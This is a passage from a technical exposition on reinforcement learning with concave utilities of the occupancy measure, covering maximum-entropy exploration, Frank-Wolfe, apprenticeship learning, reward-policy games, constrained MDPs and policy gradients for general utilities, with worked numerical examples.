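The bound again depends on the number of states. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, it requires solving about 25 million planning problems and estimating each visit frequency to within about one part in eight million. It shows that the method runs in polynomial time, but it is not a practical guide to choosing the settings of an experiment.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent must also learn them. Hazan and colleagues' planner treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and assigns the highest possible reward to all other states. The best policy for this modified problem either does nearly as well in the real environment or soon reaches an unknown state, where it gathers new data. The agent keeps its transition counts between iterations, although the pseudo-reward changes.

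Estimating d takes more work. The algorithm needs about β/ε estimates, each accurate to about ε/β, and the number of runs per estimate grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. The total is of order β³/ε³ runs, or |S|³/ε⁶ for entropy. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) reduces the sample complexity to order H²|S||A|/ε², for runs of H steps and |A| actions. With 20 states, 4 actions, runs of 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give 8 billion and 800,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also studies the entropy of whole runs, an objective close to the action-entropy problem with its soft Bellman equation, and for that objective the sample complexity grows only as 1/ε.

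### Experiments with maximum state entropy

Hazan and colleagues tested the loop on three simulated control tasks without reward from the environment. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In Pendulum, a motor swings a rod. Ant is a four-legged walking robot with a 29-dimensional state. They compared the mixture with an agent that acts at random on all three tasks.

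The density oracle counted visits on a grid, with 10 × 9 cells for MountainCar and 8 × 8 for Pendulum. For Ant, the grid covered the robot's horizontal position and a random projection of the other 27 dimensions down to 5. It had 16 intervals for each position coordinate and 15 for each of the rest, or about 194 million cells. Each iteration ended with 10 runs of the mixture, each 10,000 steps long, to estimate its visit frequencies. These 100,000 steps can visit at most about 0.05% of the cells, so the estimate of d for Ant was very sparse.

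The experiments used the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and d as the objective, instead of the entropy. With this objective, the pseudo-reward for a state is proportional to 1/d(s), which favours rare states more strongly than entropy does. If an agent spends 0.9 of its time in one state and 0.1 in another, the pseudo-rewards are 0.56 and 5, compared with −0.89 and 1.30 under entropy.

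Hazan and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning methods as planners. For MountainCar and Pendulum, they used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with 400 and 200 episodes per iteration, and started each policy from the previous one. For Ant, they used Soft Actor-Critic, with 30 episodes of 5,000 steps per iteration. The entropy of the visited states rose steadily in all three tasks, and the agent learned to reach the accessible states within a few iterations. In Ant, the robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time as the mixture gained policies, on average over 20 executions. The results show that the loop works with neural-network planners and crude density estimates, but not how it compares with other exploration methods, because random action was the only baseline.

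High state entropy also does not guarantee that the agent learns how its environment works. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with a starting state, two final states and two possible worlds. The action "test" leads to final state 0 in one world and final state 1 in the other, so taking it once reveals which world the agent is in. The action "random" leads to either final state with probability ½ in both worlds. Entropy is highest when the agent ends in each final state half the time, so every entropy-maximising policy takes "random" and does not learn which world it is in. The example assumes that the agent cannot restart. An agent that restarts many times during training, as in Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, would try "test" while learning the transition probabilities.

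### Turning a mixture into one policy

Frank-Wolfe returns a list of policies with shares αᵢ, which can be awkward to store and run. The flow constraints provide a way to replace the list with one stationary policy: average the occupancy measures and divide, as before. Written in terms of the original policies, this is

π(a|s) = Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ(s).

The action probabilities of each policy thus count in proportion to how often that policy visits s.

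Suppose a mixture gives two policies equal shares. The first reaches B with probability 0.9 and chooses X there, and the second reaches B with probability 0.1 and chooses Y. Runs that miss B end in Z. The mixture therefore ends in X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. The first policy accounts for 90% of the mixture's visits to B, so the single policy must choose X there with probability 0.9. It reaches B half the time, so it ends in X with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the same as the mixture.

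Averaging the action probabilities instead would give X and Y probability ½ each at B. The agent would still reach B half the time, but it would end in X and Y with probability 0.25 each. If an expert had produced the frequencies 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, the mixture would match them exactly, while the averaged policy would have a squared distance of 0.08 from them.

The single policy has the same visit frequencies as the mixture, so it has the same F, but its individual runs can differ from the mixture's. This matters when the objective is evaluated on a single run.

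The formula requires every policy's visit frequency in every state. A table of these frequencies is infeasible for Ant, where Hazan and colleagues instead ran the mixture itself. This requires keeping the network from every iteration.

### The origin in imitation learning

Frank-Wolfe had already been used in reinforcement learning under another name. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) consider an agent that watches an expert without knowing the expert's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as driving in the right lane or having just hit another car. A policy's feature expectations μ are the expected discounted totals of these features, so its expected return under weights w is w · μ. If the agent's feature expectations are within distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of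 the expert's for all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The agent can therefore match the expert's return without knowing the weights.

Their projection method starts with any policy. Each iteration subtracts the current mixture's feature expectations from the expert's, uses the difference as reward weights, and solves the ordinary problem for that reward. It then moves the mixture's feature expectations along the line towards those of the new policy, stopping at the point nearest to the expert's.

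Zahavy and colleagues showed in 2019 that this method is Frank-Wolfe. The weights are the gradient of minus half the squared distance to the expert, and moving to the nearest point on the line is a line search for the step η that improves F the most. They note that, despite its name, the method avoids projecting onto the polytope of feature expectations. Computing that polytope would require evaluating every deterministic policy. The standard theory of Frank-Wolfe gives an iteration bound of order k/((1−γ)²ε²), which improves on Abbeel and Ng's own bound by a logarithmic factor.

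The reward shrinks towards zero as the agent's feature expectations approach the expert's, so we cannot infer what the expert wants from the last pseudo-reward. Abbeel and Ng claim that the agent performs as well as the expert, not that the method recovers the expert's reward.

In a driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, on a highway where the other cars were slower. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and they chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. For a careful style, the demonstrator and the agent each spent 60% of the time in the right lane. For a style that tried to hit other cars, the collision feature was 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the agent, but the agent spent 32% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the demonstrator. In a second test, on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, the agent needed far fewer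 expert runs than methods that copied the expert's actions directly.

### Faster variants

A line search removes the overshoot in the example with three equal targets, because it sets the step to 0 once the mixture is on target. It does not help much when the optimum lies on the edge of the polytope, as an expert's frequencies often do.

Suppose the expert ends in X half the time and in Y the other half, but the mixture starts with "always Z". With a line search, the share of "always Z" falls from 1 to 0.25, then to 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11. The algorithm can reduce this share only by adding other policies, and near the optimum it adds them in small amounts.

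An away step moves d away from a policy already in the mixture by cutting that policy's share and scaling up the others. When the share of "always Z" is 0.13, one away step cuts it to 0.0015 and reduces the squared distance from 0.029 to 0.002, whereas an ordinary step would reduce it only to 0.023. At each iteration, the variant of Zahavy and colleagues uses the gradient to choose between the two kinds of step.

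With away steps, each iteration multiplies the gap by at most exp(−ρ), where ρ = C²/(8D²) for the squared distance to an expert. D is again the largest distance within the polytope, and C measures how far its faces are from the corners that do not lie on them. Nobody has expressed C in terms of the MDP, and it may be small. If C is a hundredth of D, halving the gap is guaranteed to take no more than about 55,000 iterations. In tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a three-lane highway, with 10 runs each, away steps clearly outperformed line search alone. The advantage grew when more computation went into the planner and the estimates of feature expectations. The guarantee requires F to be smooth and strongly concave, so it does not cover unsmoothed entropy.

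The fully corrective variant recomputes the shares of all policies at every iteration. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) shows that this is Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm, the max-margin method, which looks for a reward under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng report that their two methods converged at similar speeds on their grid, with the projection method slightly ahead, although Zahavy and colleagues cite their experiments as confirming that the max-margin method is faster. The 2021 paper also shows that basic Frank-Wolfe is one pairing of algorithms for the two players in a game where one player chooses a policy and the other a reward.

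### Estimating visit frequencies in large spaces

Many existing programs can do the planning, but Frank-Wolfe also needs an estimate of d, which the agent usually obtains by running its policies. For imitation, Zahavy and colleagues prove that Frank-Wolfe keeps its standard rate if the number of runs in iteration t grows as (t+1)². Reaching a gap of ε then takes about 1/ε iterations and 1/ε³ runs. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old data would reduce the number of runs to 1/ε². The agent would estimate the transition probabilities from all runs so far and use them to calculate the frequencies of each new policy.

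*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids repeated runs. It derives its reward from the long-run visit distribution and solves for the policy with an eigenvector calculation. In grid worlds with deterministic transitions, its policies explored about as well as those from methods that rely on runs.

In continuous spaces an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits is useless without a grid, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the dimension. According to *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026), researchers commonly replace counts with prediction errors or estimates of state entropy. Prediction errors are large in unfamiliar states because the predictor has had little training there. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes entropy-based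 methods that compress each state to a few numbers, using either a trained network or one with fixed random weights. RE3, which uses fixed random weights, treats a state as rare if its nearest neighbours in the compressed space are far away.

Such estimates take little compute, but they measure novelty in the compressed space. Two states that the network maps close together count as the same place, even if they matter differently to the task. Many of these methods also update the reward while the policy is still learning. The convergence proof does not apply to them, because it assumes that the planner nearly solves each problem with the reward held fixed before the next one begins.

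### Collecting data with several policies

Frank-Wolfe can also plan scientific measurements. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (Mutný, Janik and Krause, 2022) considers an agent that measures an unknown quantity at the states it visits and wants to reduce the uncertainty of its estimate. The objective is a convex function of the visit frequencies, and the transition probabilities are known, so the algorithm can compute the best mixture before the agent takes any measurements. Mutný, Janik and Krause apply the method to planning drone flights that map *Beilschmiedia*, a genus of African trees, and to choosing when to draw blood from patients in a drug study, with at most five samples per patient.

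If the agent then draws a policy from the mixture for every run, it repeats some measurements and misses others. In the example with X, Y and Z, three runs of the ideal mixture reach all three states with a probability of only 2/9. Mutný and colleagues therefore compute the pseudo-reward from the states visited so far and choose each new policy to fill the gaps, which in the example means visiting each state once in three runs. In grid worlds, the excess uncertainty fell roughly as 1/T² with the number of runs T, compared with 1/√T for drawing from a fixed mixture. They also tried running whichever policy had received the fewest runs relative to its share. This worked very well in the drug study but did worse in the grid worlds as the transitions became more random, because it does not take into account which states earlier runs visited.

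When several copies of a simulator run in parallel, each agent can take a different policy. *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) splits entropy as in the A/B example, with agents in place of branches. The entropy of an equal mixture is the agents' average entropy plus their average KL divergence from the mixture, which measures diversity. If three agents always go to X, Y and Z respectively, each has an entropy of 0 and the mixture has an entropy of log 3 ≈ 1.10, all of it from diversity. Three identical agents that choose evenly at random have the same mixture entropy with no diversity, but if each runs once, together they reach all three states only 2/9 of the time.

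De Paola and colleagues train the agents together by policy gradient rather than Frank-Wolfe, and maximise the entropy of the data the agents collect in one set of runs. They tested teams of 2, 4 and 6 agents on two 43-state grids, one with two rooms joined by a corridor and the other a maze. The baseline was a single agent with the same total number of runs. The teams reached higher entropy and visited more distinct states in both layouts. The researchers then trained Q-learning only on the stored data, with a reward at one goal state, and repeated this for every possible goal. The learner could reach far more of the goals with the teams' data than with the single agent's.

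## The same problem as a game between a policy and a reward

Frank-Wolfe alternates between computing a reward from the visit frequencies so far and finding the best policy for that reward. If a separate algorithm does each step, the two play a game in which one picks policies and the other picks rewards. The game explains why averaging the policies works, and it also covers several methods other than Frank-Wolfe, including the standard way to impose a limit on cost.

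### Rewards as tangents

A concave F lies on or below each of its tangent surfaces, so F(d) is the height at d of the lowest one. A tangent is a linear function, which a list of slopes r and a constant G(r) describe completely:

F(d) = min over r of { r · d + G(r) }, where G(r) = max over x of { F(x) − r · x }.

G is the Fenchel conjugate of F, up to the sign changes that turn a convex function into a concave one. For example, if F(x) = −x², then G(r) = r²/4. The minimum of rx + r²/4 over r is then −x², reached at r = −2x, which is the slope of F at x.

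Maximising F over the polytope then becomes

max over d of min over r of { r · d + G(r) } = min over r of max over d of { r · d + G(r) }.

The minimax theorem allows the swap because the payoff L(d,r) = r · d + G(r) is linear in d and convex in r. This is a zero-sum game in which the policy player chooses d to raise L and the reward player chooses r to lower it. Once r is fixed, G(r) is a constant, so the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

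When the agent starts at B and chooses between X and Y to maximise entropy, G(r) is the sum of exp(−1 − r) over the two final states. The reward player's best choice is −0.31 for both states, which gives a payoff of −0.31 + 1 = 0.69 whatever the policy does. But the only policy that solves the game is the one that chooses X and Y with equal probability. Against "always X", the reward player can set the reward for X to −1 and raise the reward for Y without limit, and the payoff falls towards 0, the entropy of that policy. A policy that solves the game must guarantee a payoff of 0.69 against every reward, which is a stronger requirement than being optimal for the reward player's best choice.

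### Why the average converges

Zahavy and colleagues turn the game into a meta-algorithm, a template that takes one algorithm for each player. In each of K rounds, the reward player picks a reward r_k using the visit frequencies of all earlier policies, and the policy player then picks a policy with visit frequencies d_k. The output is d̄, the average of d₁ to d_K, which is the occupancy measure of a mixture that weights the K policies equally.

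The proof needs one property of each player. A player's average regret is the amount per round by which the best single choice in hindsight would have beaten its actual choices. Let R₁ bound the policy player's average regret and R₂ the reward player's, and let d\* be the best occupancy measure. Then

F(d̄) = min over r of (1/K) Σ L(d_k, r) (L is linear in d)
≥ (1/K) Σ L(d_k, r_k) − R₂ (reward player's regret)
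≥ (1/K) Σ L(d\*, r_k) − R₁ − R₂ (policy player's regret)
≥ F(d\*) − R₁ − R₂ (every tangent lies on or above F).

Neither player has to converge to a fixed strategy. Many standard algorithms have an average regret proportional to 1/√K, and when both players use such algorithms, the gap also shrinks as 1/√K.

The simplest reward player, follow the leader, picks the reward that would have done best against all earlier policies. Because the payoff is linear in d, this is the best reward against their average d, so it equals the gradient of F at that average. Online mirror descent instead limits how far the reward moves from its previous value in each round. The simplest policy player, best response, solves the ordinary problem for the current reward. Its regret is never positive, because it chooses the policy after the reward is fixed. A policy player that uses less computation makes only one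 update per round with a standard learning algorithm.

Follow the leader paired with best response is exactly Frank-Wolfe with steps of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The table for the agent with final states X, Y and Z is therefore a record of five rounds of this game. Other pairings give other known methods:

| Objective to maximise | Reward player | Policy player | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | follow the leader | standard learning | ordinary reinforcement learning |
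| Minus the squared distance to an expert | follow the leader | best response | Abbeel and Ng's projection method |
| State entropy | follow the leader | best response | Hazan and colleagues' exploration method |
| Minus the largest gap to the expert in any one entry | mirror descent | best response | multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning |
| Minus the KL divergence from an expert | follow the leader | standard learning | GAIL |
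| Expected reward with a limit on cost | mirror descent | standard learning | primal-dual methods for constrained MDPs |

In the fourth row, the conjugate limits the reward player to rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The reward player looks for the reward on which the agent falls furthest behind the expert, and the agent then trains on that reward.

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to tell the agent's visits from the expert's and rewards the agent for visits that the classifier cannot attribute to it. Zahavy and colleagues derive the classifier's output as the gradient of an objective, the average KL divergence of the two visit distributions from their equal mixture. If the agent visits a state four times as often as the expert, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to the agent, and the agent's reward there is, up to a constant factor,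 −(log 0.8 − log 0.5) = −0.47. DIAYN, which trains several policies to behave differently, uses the same quantity with the opposite sign. It rewards each policy for visits that identify it, so the objective it maximises is convex.

The game can still run when F is not concave, but the tangents then describe the lowest concave function above F, not F itself. Suppose the agent chooses Y with probability q, and F = (2q − 1)², which is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. The lowest concave function above it is 1 everywhere. An equal mixture of "always X" and "always Y" therefore solves the game, even though its F is 0, the lowest possible value. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the maximum of F can still be bounded. For any reward r, it is at most the best return plus G(r), and it is at least F(d̄). In this example the bounds are 1 and 0, so they don't show which policy to use.

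### Learning the transitions during the game

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the amount of data the agent needs depends on the policy player. Zahavy and colleagues first consider a policy player that solves each round's problem nearly exactly from fresh samples. If the reward player's average regret after K rounds falls as 1/K, reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε rounds of up to 1/ε² samples each, so 1/ε³ in total. If that regret falls only as 1/√K, it takes about 1/ε² rounds, and the total rises to 1/ε⁴.

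UCRL2 plans with the most favourable transition probabilities its data allow and keeps the data from round to round. It needs 1/ε² samples in total. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, the three totals are 1,000, 10,000 and 100 samples, the last being for UCRL2.

The comparison is too favourable to both methods, because it assumes the reward player knows the true visit frequencies. Estimating those frequencies from new runs for every policy brings the number of samples needed back to order 1/ε³. The UCRL2 bound also grows as 1/δ², where δ is the allowed probability of failure, so lowering δ from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound by 100. Zahavy and colleagues expect that the 1/δ² factor can be reduced to a logarithm of 1/δ.

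Reusing old data can restore the 1/ε² rate, as Zahavy and colleagues conjectured. Marin Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025) achieved that rate for runs of a fixed length in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting and uses them to calculate the current policy's frequencies. It then chooses the next policy to maximise the pseudo-reward plus a bonus, minus a KL penalty for departing from a slightly smoothed copy of the current policy. This update is easy to compute because a KL penalty on action probabilities passes the scaling test and so has a soft Bellman equation.

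The bonus is larger for state-action pairs that the agent has rarely tried. Without it, the agent could avoid a region because its estimate of the transitions there is wrong, and would then never gather the data to correct the estimate.

After T runs of length N, the total shortfall against the best fixed policy is of order N³|S|^{3/2}√(|A|T), ignoring logarithms. This holds even if the objective changes from run to run, as long as the agent learns the whole function F after each run. If F stays the same, then because F is concave, the mixture of all the policies does at least as well as the policies do on average. The mixture's gap is at most the total shortfall divided by T, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs.

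The constants are so large that for 20 states, 4 actions, runs of 10 steps and slopes of at most 1, the formula gives about three trillion runs to reach ε = 0.1. In practice the method needed far fewer. On an 11 × 11 grid with four rooms, it reached three target cells much faster than an earlier algorithm without the bonus. In a second task with cells to avoid, it reached the goal within 1,000 iterations, which the earlier algorithm failed to do.

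If the agent observes only the value of F after each run, and not its slopes, the total shortfall grows as T^{3/4}, so reaching an average shortfall of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs. Marin Moreno and colleagues prove this assuming either that every action can lead from any state to any other with some minimum probability, or that the agent knows the transitions in advance.

All of these bounds grow with the number of states. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) removes this dependence for environments whose transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features of the state and action. Its first setting also assumes known features of the next state. There, the agent can express any policy's visit frequencies in terms of that policy's average features, so it does not need to count visits to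 each state.

An algorithm that collects new runs for every policy needs 1/ε⁴ runs. A second algorithm collects one run per policy and estimates the current policy's average features from all the stored runs, working backwards through the steps. It needs 1/ε² runs, but its guarantee includes an extra error that depends on how well a restricted class of policies can represent each update. Lin and colleagues also extend the second algorithm to the case where the features of the next state are unknown. The guarantees apply to the mixture of all the policies. They require F to be smooth, so entropy needs a smoothing constant here too.

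### One population instead of two players

In the theorem about a crowd whose members earn the slopes of F, the population replaces the reward player, because the distribution of agents over states and actions determines the reward. Researchers call such models mean-field games. Geist and colleagues use the connection to transfer results in both directions between these games and the optimisation of F.

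A concave F corresponds exactly to a monotone game, one in which

(d′ − d) · (∇F(d′) − ∇F(d)) ≤ 0

for any two distributions d and d′. In words, when the crowd moves, rewards tend to fall where it has grown. For entropy, moving from an even split to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the slope of the crowded state from −0.31 to −0.89 and raises that of the empty one from −0.31 to 1.30, so the left side is −0.88. If F is strictly concave, only one distribution is an equilibrium.

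The usual measure of progress in these games is exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs fixed. When the reward is ∇F(d), exploitability is the Frank-Wolfe stopping bound, which is 0 at the optimum.

Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of past play, is also Frank-Wolfe. This equivalence gave the first convergence rate for discrete-time fictitious play in a mean-field game. Geist and colleagues applied an online mirror descent method from mean-field games to concave utilities, and it converged much faster than fictitious play in their numerical tests. The equivalence covers only games whose rewards are the slopes of some F and whose transitions do not depend on the crowd, which excludes traffic in which a jam slows everyone down.

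### Limits on cost

A constrained MDP asks for the highest expected reward r · d while a second expected total c · d, such as fuel or risk, stays within a budget C. It fits the game if F(d) is r · d within the budget and minus infinity outside it. The tangents that matter have slopes r − λc with λ ≥ 0, so the reward player chooses a single number λ, the price of a unit of cost. The payoff is

r · d − λ (c · d − C).

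Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of a budget, the safe action gives 0 and uses 0, and the policy may use at most 0.5 units on average. With a multiplier λ on the budget constraint, a policy that takes the risky action with probability p has payoff p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ. If λ is below 1, it is best to always take the risky action, and if λ is above 1, it is best to always take the safe one. At λ = 1 all policies tie. The best policy within the budget has p = ½, but no value of λ makes it the only policy that maximises the payoff.

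Suppose the price now rises after each round by 0.4 times the amount the cost is over budget, or falls by 0.4 times the amount it is under.

| Round | Price | Best policy | Average share of risky actions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | always risky | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | always risky | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | always risky | 1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | always safe | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.9 | always risky | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.1 | always safe | 0.67 |
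| 7 | 0.9 | always risky | 0.71 |

The policy swings forever, but its average approaches ½. The total overspend always equals the total change in price divided by 0.4. The price never goes above 1.1, so the total overspend never exceeds 1.5, and the average overspend after K rounds is at most 1.5/K. A smaller step narrows the swings in price but not in the policy.

Policies can still oscillate when they are updated gradually. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a common method that takes one policy gradient step per update of the Lagrange multiplier. Its policies oscillated on a similar problem with one state and two actions.

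The mixture meets the limit only on average over the randomly drawn policies. In the example, half the runs incur a cost of 1 per step, twice the limit, and the other half incur none. Dividing the mixture's state-action visit frequencies by its state visit frequencies would give a single policy with the same expected cost, but this is usually infeasible with neural networks, so practitioners tend to deploy the last policy, which has no guarantee.

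A good single policy need not randomise much. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that, with M limits, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, the agent therefore has to mix two actions in at most one state.

### Bellman's principle under a budget

Limits on expected cost also bring back time inconsistency, even though the objective and the limit are both linear. Haviv gave the standard example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and Chong, Miller and Adaska work through its numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). From the start, the process moves with probability ½ to a region with no reward, where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between two further regions. Action a leads to a reward of 10 per step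 and few bad states, while action b leads to a reward of 20 per step and bad states 0.1 of the time. The expected frequency of bad states must not exceed 0.125.

When the agent plans from the start, b gives ½ × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so the agent must choose a. When the agent starts or replans at y, b gives 0.1, which is within the limit, and the agent prefers it. As with entropy, the best action depends on what happens in a branch that the agent did not enter.

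Chong and colleagues repair the principle by changing the budget. The unlucky branch uses ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 of it. That leaves 0.025 for the branch to y, which has probability ½, so the limit at y is 0.025 / ½ = 0.05. The original plan is optimal under that stricter limit. They also show that a Bellman equation with the reward r − λc holds, with the same λ, in every state the plan can reach.

The leftover budget can also be too large to constrain the agent at all. In another of their examples, the agent may be broke at most 0.3 of the time on average, and saving money keeps that frequency at 0.2 if the agent does not win the lottery. If the chance of winning is 1%, the unused 0.1 on 99% of runs raises the limit on the other 1% by 9.9, to 10.2. No frequency can exceed 1, so an agent that wins can squander everything without breaking the constraint.

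Haviv recommended imposing the limit on every run instead of on the average. A policy that meets such a limit from the start also meets it from every state it reaches, so replanning does no harm. But in his example no policy meets it, because the region with no reward exceeds 0.125 on its own. Chong and colleagues conclude that limits should apply only to outcomes that the agent's decisions can affect. Under such limits, b is the right choice from both the start and y.

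Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, shows that when the cost of a run is a discounted total, a problem that limits this cost on every run can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP and solved by dynamic programming. The agent can track how much of the limit remains, much as it tracked the reward so far for risk objectives.

### Making the last policy the right one

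The swings happen because the best policy jumps when the price crosses 1. An action-entropy bonus with temperature τ smooths the jump. In the one-state example, the best share of risky actions becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1 and the same price rule, p is 0.993, 0.954, 0.771, 0.532 and 0.500 in the first five rounds, then stays at 0.500. The fixed step of 0.4 works because it is below 8τ = 0.8. At τ = 0.01, the same step would make the policy swing again. A lower temperature distorts the original problem less, but it needs smaller price steps and so more rounds.

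This trade-off sets the convergence rates. Lu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² policy gradient evaluations give a final policy within ε of optimal, in both reward and cost, if the entropy-regularised problem is solved nearly exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. Their method also adds a small penalty on the multiplier. With only one policy update per multiplier update, it takes about 1/ε^3.5 evaluations, compared with 1/ε^2.75 for two and 1/ε^2.375 for three. These rates assume that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare and that the first problem is solved accurately. Unlike most earlier guarantees, they do not require a start distribution that includes every state.

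*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, offers a second remedy. It replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty that grows with the square of the overspend. The effective multiplier becomes λ + β × overspend, or 0 if that is negative. With β = 4 and λ = 0, the agent settles at p = 0.75, where the effective multiplier is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and neither action is better. The algorithm then raises λ by half of β times the overspend. In the next two rounds p is 0.625 and 0.5625, so the overspend halves each time and the policy never jumps.

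The drawback of this remedy is that the problem inside each round is no longer linear in d, because the penalty weight depends on the policy's own visit frequencies. The agent therefore has to solve a concave-utility problem in every round, and no Bellman equation on the original states applies. Lu and colleagues solve it with a policy gradient method whose pseudo-reward changes as the policy does. The final policy is within ε of optimal after about 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total. With neural-network policies on simulated robot tasks with safety limits, the method performed about as well as heavily engineered baselines, including PPO with a weighted penalty on cost.

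## Policy gradients for functions of the occupancy measure

In every round, the augmented Lagrangian method uses a policy gradient method to maximise a nonlinear function of the visit frequencies. A policy gradient method stores a single policy with parameters θ and repeatedly changes θ in the direction that raises F fastest. For an ordinary reward, the policy gradient theorem gives this direction, and the theorem carries over to general utilities with one change.

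### The general gradient is an ordinary one

Let d_θ be the occupancy measure of the policy with parameters θ. For a fixed reward r the objective is r · d_θ, and the policy gradient theorem states that

∇_θ (r · d_θ) = Σₛ d_θ(s) Σₐ Q(s,a) ∇_θ π_θ(a|s),

where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Changing an action probability matters more in states the agent visits often and for actions that lead to high returns. The right-hand side contains no derivative of d_θ, which would be hard to measure.

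For a general F, the chain rule gives

∇_θ F(d_θ) = Σₛₐ ∂F/∂d(s,a) × ∇_θ d_θ(s,a).

The chain rule gives ∇_θ F(d_θ) = Σₛₐ [∂F/∂d(s,a)] ∇_θ d_θ(s,a). For a fixed reward r, it gives ∇_θ (r · d_θ) = Σₛₐ r(s,a) ∇_θ d_θ(s,a). The two sums are identical if r(s,a) = ∂F/∂d(s,a), evaluated at the current d_θ. The gradient of F is therefore the ordinary policy gradient with the pseudo-reward ∇F(d_θ) in place of the reward. This holds for any differentiable F, concave or not.

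In the A/B example, the objective is the entropy of the final state, and A always leads to X. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses Y at B. At p = 0.5, a quarter of the runs end in Y and three quarters in X, so the pseudo-rewards are −(log 0.75 + 1) = −0.712 for X and −(log 0.25 + 1) = 0.386 for Y. The agent reaches B half the time, and raising p moves probability from X to Y, so the gradient is ½ × (0.386 + 0.712) = 0.549. The gradient is positive, and the best policy has p = 1.

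An agent can estimate the same number from runs without knowing the transition probabilities. For each action, it multiplies the pseudo-reward collected afterwards by the gradient of log π_θ(a|s), and it averages the results over runs. In the example, a quarter of the runs choose Y at B and contribute 0.386 × 2, another quarter choose X and contribute −0.712 × (−2), and the runs through A contribute 0 because they involve no choice. The average is again 0.549.

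The pseudo-reward depends on θ, but the algorithm must treat it as a constant when differentiating. For example, if F(d) = −d² for a single frequency d, the pseudo-reward is the slope, −2d. Multiplying this by d and differentiating the whole product, −2d², would give −4d, twice the correct gradient.

### A critic for a moving reward

Most policy gradient methods use a critic, a learned estimate of Q. With the pseudo-reward r = ∇F(d_θ) frozen, as in Frank-Wolfe, the critic has a valid Bellman equation,

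Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π_θ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′).

The equation holds only until the policy changes. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the pseudo-reward for Y falls from 0.386 to −0.201 and the one for X rises from −0.712 to −0.402. With a fixed reward for the final state, the value of choosing Y at B would not change. The critic therefore has to track changes in both the policy and the reward. A program that reuses stored experience also has to recompute the stored rewards.

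Q-learning does not carry over in this way, because the policy that is best for the frozen reward generally does not maximise F. Milosevic and Scherf suggest that future work look for a localised version of Q-learning. This would be useful in practice because Q-learning can reuse old data, while most policy gradient methods need new runs after each update.

### A gradient without visit counts

The general theorem requires ∇F(d), and computing that usually requires d. Estimates of a distribution over a large space converge slowly, so Zhang and colleagues look for the gradient in another way. They use the conjugate G, with which F(d) is the minimum over rewards r of r · d + G(r). Write R(r) = r · d_θ for the ordinary expected return under r, and let x be a candidate direction for θ. Their variational policy gradient theorem states that the gradient of F is the limit, as δ shrinks to 0, of the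 x that solves

max over x of min over r of { R(r) + δ x · ∇_θ R(r) + G(r) − (δ/2)|x|² }.

The first two terms approximate the return under r after θ moves by δx. Adding G(r) and minimising over r gives the value of F at the shifted visit frequencies. The maximisation over x then trades off the increase in F against a penalty for long moves, and its solution approaches the gradient as δ goes to 0. In the A/B example at p = 0.5, the solution is x = 0.486 for δ = 0.1, 0.542 for δ = 0.01, and 0.549 in the limit.

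This formula uses the data only through ordinary returns and ordinary policy gradients, which the agent can estimate for any r from its runs. The algorithm stores a table of pseudo-rewards and a running estimate of x. At each step it samples a visited state-action pair, lowers that pair's pseudo-reward, adjusts the whole table by the derivative of the conjugate, and moves x towards the ordinary policy gradient for the current table. Frequently visited pairs therefore end up with low pseudo-rewards.

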